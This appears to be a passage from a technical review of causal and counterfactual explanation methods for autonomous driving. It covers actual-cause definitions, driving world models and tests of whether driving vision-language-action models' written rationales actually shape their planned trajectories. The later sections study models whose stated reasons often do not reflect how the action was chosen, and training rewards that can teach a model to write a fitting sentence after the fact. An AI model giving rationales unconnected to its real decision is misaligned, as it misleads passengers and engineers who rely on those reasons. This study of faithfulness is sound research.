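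In the CEMA user study, 54 people wrote explanations of the car's behaviour, and 200 others rated the best of these alongside CEMA's. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3 out of 5 and the human ones 0.16 lower, not a significant difference (p = 0.21). When no labels showed which explanations came from CEMA, its explanations scored 0.22 higher than the human ones, which was significant. People trusted self-driving cars slightly more after seeing the explanations, but their trust remained low. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do.

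Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, compare just two worlds. They explain human drivers in recorded traffic, so they can't rerun the decision-maker and have to estimate what each driver cared about. For a driver A, they simulate every action that A could have taken and look for weights p such that

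r(ô)·p ≈ e^(−d(o, ô)),

where o is what really happened, ô is a simulated outcome and d is the distance between them. The vector r(ô) scores the outcome on lane position, distance to the vehicle ahead, high speed, low speed and collision forces, and includes a constant. The weights, or *reward profile*, therefore favour outcomes like the one that A brought about.

To test whether driver C's action caused driver A's, the method plans for A twice, once in the observed world and once in a world where C carries on as before. If the two plans differ by more than a threshold, C's action counts as a cause. In one recorded scene, C accelerates just before A merges from a slip road. In the plan for the world where C does not accelerate, A slows down before merging. Comparing two plans is safer than comparing a plan with what A actually did, because an error that the planner makes in both worlds does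 not look like an effect of C's action.

On 115 scenes from German motorways, the method found up to 83.5% of the causal links. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of links found with the share of reported links that were real, was 0.768. An earlier version that used no rewards scored higher. These figures depend on an assumed answer key, in which only vehicles close together in the same lane influence each other. They measure how well the method finds interacting pairs, and a pair counts as correct even if the method gives the wrong reason. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that if their measures leave out something a driver cares about, the weights may shift to a substitute and the method may miss real causes. They did not test the explanations on people.

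### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose a car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. We replay the scene once without the red light and once without the pedestrian.

| Scene | The car |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian and red light | Stops |
| Red light only | Stops |
| Pedestrian only | Stops |
| Neither | Drives on |

If two things are each enough to stop the car, removing either one leaves it stopped, so a test that removes one thing at a time will not identify either as a cause. Backup components in language models cause the same problem.

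Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event, to deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set of other variables W, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values.
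3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The pedestrian alone fails the second condition because the light is red, so the car would still stop without the pedestrian. The light alone fails because the car would still stop for the pedestrian. Changing both makes the car drive on, so the pedestrian and the red light together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's two earlier versions allow W to take values that it did not actually have, within limits. We can then suppose that the light was green, so that the car stops only if the pedestrian is there. This makes the pedestrian a cause on those versions, and the same reasoning makes the red light a cause too.

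The answer changes if the software checks the light first and looks for pedestrians only when the light is green. The table above stays the same, but in the actual scene the pedestrian check never ran, so we can hold "stops for a pedestrian" at its actual value of "no". The car would then have driven on if the light had been green, so the red light is the cause and the pedestrian is not part of it. An investigator can't distinguish the two designs by replaying the whole scene, and so needs access to the software's internal steps.

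*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a loan example with the same structure. A bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects all other applicants without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she were a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had good credit, she would still have been rejected as a woman. Changing one fact at a time therefore identifies neither her gender nor her credit as the cause. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender would change the decision, which shows that her gender was the cause.

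These verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. Halpern shows that if we add variables for how an outcome came about, such as "stopped for both reasons", two partial causes can each become a full cause. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, agrees that testing definitions against intuitions has produced no consensus, then formulates twelve new ones and recommends one. An explanation can avoid the dispute over definitions by stating the counterfactual, which follows from the table: "The car would have driven on if there had been neither a pedestrian nor a red light."

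With more objects, finding such a statement requires a search. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) studied simulated crashes of a car with a neural-network controller on a track full of obstacles. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all others are removed, and a *necessary explanation* is a minimal set whose removal prevents it. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone did not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together did.

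Nineteen obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets. To avoid trying them all, Yaacov and colleagues give each obstacle a *degree of responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. The pedestrian and the red light would each score 1/2. The algorithm estimates these scores from random removals, removes the highest-scoring obstacles until the outcome changes, and then puts back any that it did not need to remove. Across 15 track designs, it needed between 5% and 78% fewer simulation runs than a search that started with the smallest sets. The necessary explanations were also more useful for working out how to avoid a crash, because moving only the obstacles in them usually led to a safe scene closer to the original than two other methods found.

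*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways to get a wrong explanation of a crash, even in a setting much simpler than traffic, where the obstacles never move by themselves. One is to include obstacles that the car had not yet detected when it crashed. The other is to treat all crashes as the same outcome. If removing one obstacle makes the car hit another, a test that checks only whether the car crashed will show no change. The same problem arises in explaining decisions. If a car stops for a traffic light, but would otherwise have stopped ten metres further on for a pedestrian, the light alone explains why it stopped where it did, although either would explain why it stopped at all.

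For larger models, Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search for one revealing set W with an average over randomly sampled sets. This gives a score instead of a yes or no, and the score becomes more accurate with more samples. But sampling may miss a cause that only a very unusual set reveals.

### Changing what the camera records

The replays above alter a list of objects, but many driving systems take camera images as input. To run such a system in a changed scene, we need the images its camera would have recorded. *Driving world models*, networks that generate video from past frames and a planned path, seem suited to producing these images, and several developers say their models can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

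Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that the usual way of asking leaves out the abduction step. In one example, a car approaches a junction and a red car then emerges from a side street. We want the video that the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The model receives the frames from before the red car appeared, H, and the new path, a′, so it samples from

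p(Y | H, a′) instead of p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺),

where Y is the video and F⁺ is the recording of what happened next. Nothing in H reveals that a red car is coming, so the generated video usually leaves it out. A driving system shown that video would find an empty junction and drive on, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that it would have done so in the real scene.

They measured this in a simulator, where they could rerun the same traffic with a different path and record the true video. A score of 1 means the generated video matches the true one, and 0 means it matches a run in which the event never happened. They then tried a simple repair in which they estimated the depth of the recorded scene, moved the recorded pixels to the new camera position, and had the world model fill in only what the recording did not show.

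| World model | Usual method | With the recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, all 186 cases | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Vista, car from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| DrivingWorld, all 186 cases | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| DrivingWorld, car from a side street | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The improvement is large, but the task was narrow. The other vehicles followed scripts, the videos covered one second, and only the car's own motion changed. Zhang and colleagues did not remove a pedestrian, change the color of a traffic light, or run a driving system on the generated images. Anyone who runs a driving system on such images will also need the earlier tests for image generators, since a flaw in an image could change the system's decision.

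*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same point about abduction for world models in general. *Look Back* (2026) describes models that edit the recorded outcome while keeping its noise. This can be easier to learn than predicting a future from scratch. The paper's aim is to train agents, but explaining a decision requires the same operation.

### Robots and agents that learn from rewards

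A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A user who expected it to turn left may want to know why it turned right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a world model that runs backwards to generate an earlier state of the surroundings from which the agent would have turned left. The user can then compare that state with the real one. This is close to a backtracking counterfactual, because it traces a different decision back to different conditions. In a study with human participants, these explanations made people significantly better at identifying what in the surroundings caused the agent to fail. That is stronger evidence of usefulness than ratings or trust, but it does not show that the generated state could have occurred.

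*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a method that looks for a slightly different sequence of actions with a better result. This explains the result rather than the decision, so someone may learn that a gentler turn would have kept the robot upright without learning why it turned sharply. *Robot Pouring* (2025) similarly uses a probabilistic form of actual causation to find what caused a spill and choose better settings for the next attempt.

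*WhatIf* (2026) learns a causal world model for robots that handle objects. It infers the hidden physical properties of a scene, then predicts what each possible action would do in that same scene. The arrows in its causal graph depend on the action. For example, pushing a cup might move a plate, while lifting the cup would not. To explain why the robot chose one action over another, we would still have to run its controller on a changed version of the scene.

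### Where the variables come from

All these explanations depend on a list of variables, and the simplest source is a set of labelled objects. A simulator provides the exact position of every object, and Howard and colleagues used vehicle tracks that others had extracted from overhead footage. Even with perfect labels, an explanation can include only the variables on the list. Gyevnar and colleagues chose features that describe only how vehicles move, so their version of CEMA could never identify a red light as a cause. Leaving out a variable can also make an explanation wrong. If the list has no pedestrians, and a vehicle in the next lane stops for the same pedestrian as the car does, the regression may identify that vehicle as the cause.

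On a real road, the planner gets its list of objects from a perception module, software that detects objects in sensor data. Suppose the module mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian and the car brakes. It is true that the planner would have driven on if the module had not reported a pedestrian. But "the car braked for a pedestrian" is true only of the planner's input, because the object on the road was a bag. An investigator who replays the scene with the correct object list will see the car drive on, and may find no reason for the braking. Anyone explaining the decision therefore has to state whether the variables in the explanation describe the road or what the software detected.

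The third source is a learned representation, such as those that CITRIS and similar methods learn from recordings over time. None of the driving explanations above takes its variables from causal representation learning. The light tunnel results suggest that doing so would be risky at present, because a replay can't change the speed alone if the learned variable blends it with the gap.

We can easily catch some of these errors by replaying the original scene before changing anything and checking whether the original decision comes back. If it does not, something in the variables or the simulator is wrong. Howard and colleagues report a scene with two vehicles that probably did interact, but their method found the link only because its planner sent one of them off the road in both worlds. The real vehicle had stayed on the road, so a replay of the unchanged scene would have exposed the mistake.

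## Testing whether a driving model's stated reasons shaped its action

Some vision-language-action models for driving take in camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, write a short rationale, and then output a trajectory, the path the car plans to follow over the next few seconds. Suppose the rationale is "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", and the trajectory has the car slowing down. A passenger would conclude that the car would have kept its speed without the pedestrian. An engineer might also conclude that the sentence helped produce the trajectory. Either conclusion can be right when the other is wrong. The pedestrian may have slowed the car through the images alone, in which case the sentence is correct but had no effect. Or the model may have written the sentence when the crosswalk was empty, and the sentence then slowed the car.

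### Models that write a rationale before they drive

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model whose rationale, called a chain of causation, links a driving decision to evidence in the scene. NVIDIA trained the model on examples of such rationales, then used reinforcement learning to reward sound reasoning and agreement between rationale and trajectory. Reinforcement learning improved that agreement by 37%. The model's planning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a trajectory, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It also drove successfully in a city, with a delay of 99 milliseconds.

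These results show that the model drives better, but not that the text shapes the trajectory. Learning to write about pedestrians may improve how the network represents images, which could improve the trajectory even if the model doesn't use the text to choose it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the action. They compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, and found that the trajectory often improved even when the rationale stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding agreement between the rationale and the trajectory does not make the rationale a cause either, because the model can learn to write a sentence that fits the trajectory it would have chosen anyway.

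According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that computes Alpamayo's trajectory receives the images and the car's past motion as well as the text stating the model's reasons, so it can compute a trajectory without relying on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other designs that compute the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, with no explicit link between the two.

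Counterfactual VLA, another model from 2025, revises its choice of broad action, such as slowing down, before it outputs a trajectory (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *CausalDriveBench*). Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, list it among the works that report better driving from written reasoning. But they argue that the what-ifs in such models are usually interventional, because they concern a change of action in the current scene rather than what would have happened if, for example, a pedestrian had never appeared.

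### Objects that matter and objects that are only visible

Chembu and colleagues built CausalDriveBench to test whether driving models can identify which objects matter. The researchers sort the visible objects into three classes by asking what the car would do without each one.

- An object is *active* if removing it from the last two seconds would change the car's current speed, acceleration or heading. If S(G) is that state in scene G, object X is active when S(G) ≠ S(G without X).
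- An object is *dormant* if it is not active now but could become active through one physically possible change within half a second.
- Any other visible object is a *distractor*.

For example, at a junction, a green light may be active, a pedestrian about to step off the kerb may be dormant, and a parked car may be a distractor.

The formula misses causes that are each enough to stop the car on their own, such as the pedestrian and the red light in the last section. The labelling rules keep both as active, which is sensible but departs from the formula. Removal is also an awkward test for a green light, because removing the light doesn't make it red, and the car might well drive through a junction with no light.

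The scenes come from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, drafted a causal graph for each scene, and people corrected the drafts. Language models then used the graphs to write 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the car would still be moving if the light had been red. The benchmark also has 1,000 reference trajectories showing how the car should drive in an altered scene.

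Human reviewers changed 46% of 3,189 drafts, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor. When two people labelled 50 scenes independently, their agreement on the three classes was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.63 for telling dormant objects from the rest. A blind check of 365 finished questions found three wrong answers, so errors in the answer key can explain little of the models' poor performance.

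Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models that process images and text. The best, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four driving models scored below chance. Some models favour one answer, and the benchmark counts any reply it can't parse as wrong. Both can push a score below chance, which ignorance alone would not do, so the lowest scores partly measure trouble with the format.

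Four of the driving models share a base with one of the general-purpose models, which gives a rough estimate of what driving-specific training costs.

| Driving model | General-purpose model | General-purpose score | Driving score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| RecogDrive | InternVL-3.5-8B | 63% | 54% | 9 |
| UniDrive-VLA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 55% | 11 |
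| Alpamayo-1.5 | Cosmos-Reason-2 | 71% | 37% | 34 |

The match is not exact for RecogDrive, which started from the earlier InternVL3. Chembu and colleagues suggest that the training reward explains the differences. Alpamayo's training rewards rationales that agree with its trajectories, which may discourage correct reasoning about unusual scenes, while OpenREAD's rewards correct answers separately from driving. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on three models trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody retrained any of them with a different reward.

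Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error in ordinary driving (r = −0.1). This is limited evidence for Chembu and colleagues' conclusion that language and planning are decoupled. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. A correlation across models also can't show what happens inside any one of them. A model could follow its rationale closely and still drive badly because the rationale was wrong.

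The altered scenes test this more directly. Given a what-if premise, Orion returned nearly the same trajectory in 98.7% of cases, while WiseAD changed its trajectory appropriately in 48.7%. But a language model placed the reference trajectories point by point, and automatic checks then rejected 177 of 1,177 for collisions or for leaving the drivable area. A trajectory that passes these checks is not the only right response, so a model may be penalised for an equally good one, such as braking a little later.

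### Training a model to consider what-ifs

Oh and Lee tested whether practice with counterfactuals makes a model attend to causes. They trained five open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on videos of accidents and normal driving. One version of each model described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going. Before choosing, the other also wrote and answered a what-if question, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

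The what-ifs made most of the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 22% to 46% in videos that called for stopping, but fell from 59% to 45% in videos that called for continuing. In a separate test on videos without accidents, it braked needlessly in 69% of cases, compared with 25% for the version without what-ifs. The shift persisted after reinforcement learning, even without a special reward for stopping.

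To test whether the caution came from recognising hazards, Oh and Lee masked either the object that caused the accident or an irrelevant one in the video just before the accident, and counted how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked, but the models did not.

| Model | No what-ifs, cause masked | No what-ifs, irrelevant object masked | What-ifs, cause masked | What-ifs, irrelevant object masked |
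|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8% | 36.7% | 45.1% | 40.4% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5% | 41.6% | 38.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 39.6% | 50.8% | 51.9% |

The small gaps in the table may be due to chance. Even if the test had used all 1,344 videos in the test set, the margin of error on a difference would be about 4 percentage points, treating the two conditions as independent samples. Qwen's 2.2-point gap therefore doesn't show that it favors irrelevant objects. The results do rule out selectivity close to that of people, and they give no sign that the what-ifs made the models more selective.

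Masking a random patch of background also changed Qwen's decision in 51.9% of cases. Either the masks disturb the model, or its decisions are so unstable that almost any edit flips them. Running the unmasked video twice would help distinguish these explanations. Masking can also reveal only so much about a weak model, because if Qwen had not detected the pedestrian, hiding the pedestrian could hardly produce a meaningful change.

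The training labels, written by a larger language model, were also imperfect. In a human check, 86 of 100 were usable. Oh and Lee caution that their conclusions may not extend to specialised driving models such as Alpamayo-R1 and Counterfactual VLA.

Their results do suggest another explanation for the better driving scores that makers report. On a different dataset, a model trained with what-ifs planned a sideways movement of at least half a metre in 1.9% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a model trained without them. Most recorded driving in nuScenes is straight, so a model that rarely steers can have a low average error without understanding the scene any better.

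### Changing the rationale and keeping the scene

Masking tests whether an object affected the model's action. Researchers can test the stated reason by replacing its text and leaving the images unchanged. Chembu and colleagues did this for one scene, in which a car was accelerating through a green light. They inserted rationales that called for emergency braking, a left turn or a right turn, among others, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not change. OpenREAD's trajectory changed only when the researchers also hid the images.

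Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a much larger test and did find an effect on Alpamayo-1.5. They edited the rationales of four driving models and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. They subtracted the movement that a paraphrase caused, because any change of wording might move the trajectory a little. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events.

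| Edit | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rationale | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Have a language model rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras, for scale | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

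AutoVLA's output depends more on whether there is text in the usual place than on what the text means. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory does change with the meaning. Manalu and colleagues also tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained without reinforcement learning, which they describe as its only difference from Alpamayo-1.5. Reinforcement learning may therefore have tied the trajectory more closely to the text, which counts in NVIDIA's favour.

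Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory still depends only loosely on its stated reasons. The strongest edit to those reasons changed the trajectory by 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, and moved its end point by 2.1 metres. For comparison, a car that keeps going at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in six seconds, while one that brakes to a stop might cover 20. Some of the edits only changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", which should move the path by a metre or so, and an average can combine large changes in a few scenes with none in many others. Even so, the end point would surely have moved further if the trajectory reliably followed the stated reasons.

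Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited rationales described the path correctly. When AutoVLA stated a left or right manoeuvre, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from a second dataset. So a rationale can describe the path accurately and still have little influence on it, presumably because the images and driving instructions shape both. For Alpamayo-1.5, the stated side was right in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. That figure may understate the model's accuracy, because the measure uses the side on which the path ends. On a left-hand bend, a car that nudges right within its lane can still finish to the left of its original heading.

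In a further test, they used image-editing software to erase the object cited in the rationale. The new rationales no longer mentioned it, which is encouraging, but the new trajectory did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. They erased only cited objects, so the test does not show whether erasing an irrelevant one would have changed the trajectory just as much.

Foutter and colleagues inserted hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's rationale responded appropriately to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its trajectory in 15.4%, but both did in only 4.6%. A model they had trained for consistency between scene, rationale and trajectory reached 7.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three. They also point out that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful rationale,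 because the model may compute the action without using the text.

### A test that separates the object from the sentence

We can combine these designs into one test. Suppose an engineer collects 400 scenes in which a model plans to slow down and cites an object that software can erase. The decision counts as changed if the model no longer plans to slow down after the object is erased.

1. Run the unedited scene again with the same random seed, and feed the model its own rationale. The decision should stay the same, and if it does not, something is wrong with the set-up.
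2. Erase the cited object from every camera view, including its shadow and reflections. Let the model write a new rationale.
3. Restore the cited object and erase an irrelevant one of similar size, type and distance with the same software. Someone who has not seen the model's output should choose it.
4. Restore the images and replace the rationale with one that calls for the opposite decision. In a separate run, replace it with a paraphrase.

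Each scene should start before the car reacts to the object. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects, they left the record of the car's motion unchanged. If the car had already begun to brake for the pedestrian, that record would still show the braking, and the model might keep braking because of it, like the network that braked because the brake light was on.

These invented results show how to read the test.

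| Edit | Decisions changed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (0%) |
| Cited object erased | 220 (55%) |
| Irrelevant object erased | 60 (15%) |
| Opposite rationale | 72 (18%) |
| Paraphrase | 32 (8%) |

Each edit uses the same scenes, so the uncertainty depends on the scenes where only one of the two edits changed the decision. If b scenes changed only with the first edit and c only with the second, then for n scenes

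difference = (b − c)/n, standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Suppose that, out of 400 decisions, 180 changed only when the cited object was removed, 20 only when the irrelevant one was, and 40 in both cases. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 and a 95% confidence interval of 34 to 46. For the rationale, suppose 52 of the 400 decisions changed only with the opposite text, 12 only with the paraphrase, and 20 with both. That difference is 10 points, with an interval of about 6 to 14. The cited objects clearly influenced this model's decisions, and its rationales had a real but much smaller effect.

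| Erasing the cited object changes more decisions than erasing an irrelevant one | The opposite rationale changes more decisions than a paraphrase | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The object and the text both influence the decision |
| Yes | No | The rationale names a real cause, but the text is only a commentary |
| No | Yes | The text steers the car, but there is no evidence that the cited object does |
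| No | No | There is no evidence that either matters, though the test may be too small or the edits too disruptive |

When both the images and the rationale influence the decision, another run can show how much of an object's influence passes through the rationale. The engineer erases the object, such as a pedestrian, from the images but gives the model its original rationale, which still mentions it. If 190 decisions change, compared with 220 when the model wrote a new rationale, most of the object's influence came directly from the images. This result calls for some caution because a rationale that mentions a pedestrian missing from the images is an unusual input.

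A passenger usually asks about one drive, and an average over 400 scenes does not show whether the stated reason shaped the decision in that drive. In the 180 scenes where erasing the cited object changed the decision but erasing the other object did not, the engineer has good evidence that the model would not have planned to slow down without the cited object, especially if the result holds for several random seeds and several versions of the filled-in background. In the 40 scenes where erasing either object changed the decision, the editing itself may have caused the change. In the other 180, the model still planned to slow down without the cited object, so a passenger who took the rationale to mean otherwise would be misled. The cited object may still be part of the cause if a red light would also have been enough to make the model slow down, which the engineer can check by erasing both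 the object and the light.

All these experiments used recorded scenes, where the model plans a path but the car never follows it. To run the test on a decision by a car in service, an investigator would need the logged images and motion record, the exact version of the model, and a way to insert text before the model plans its path.
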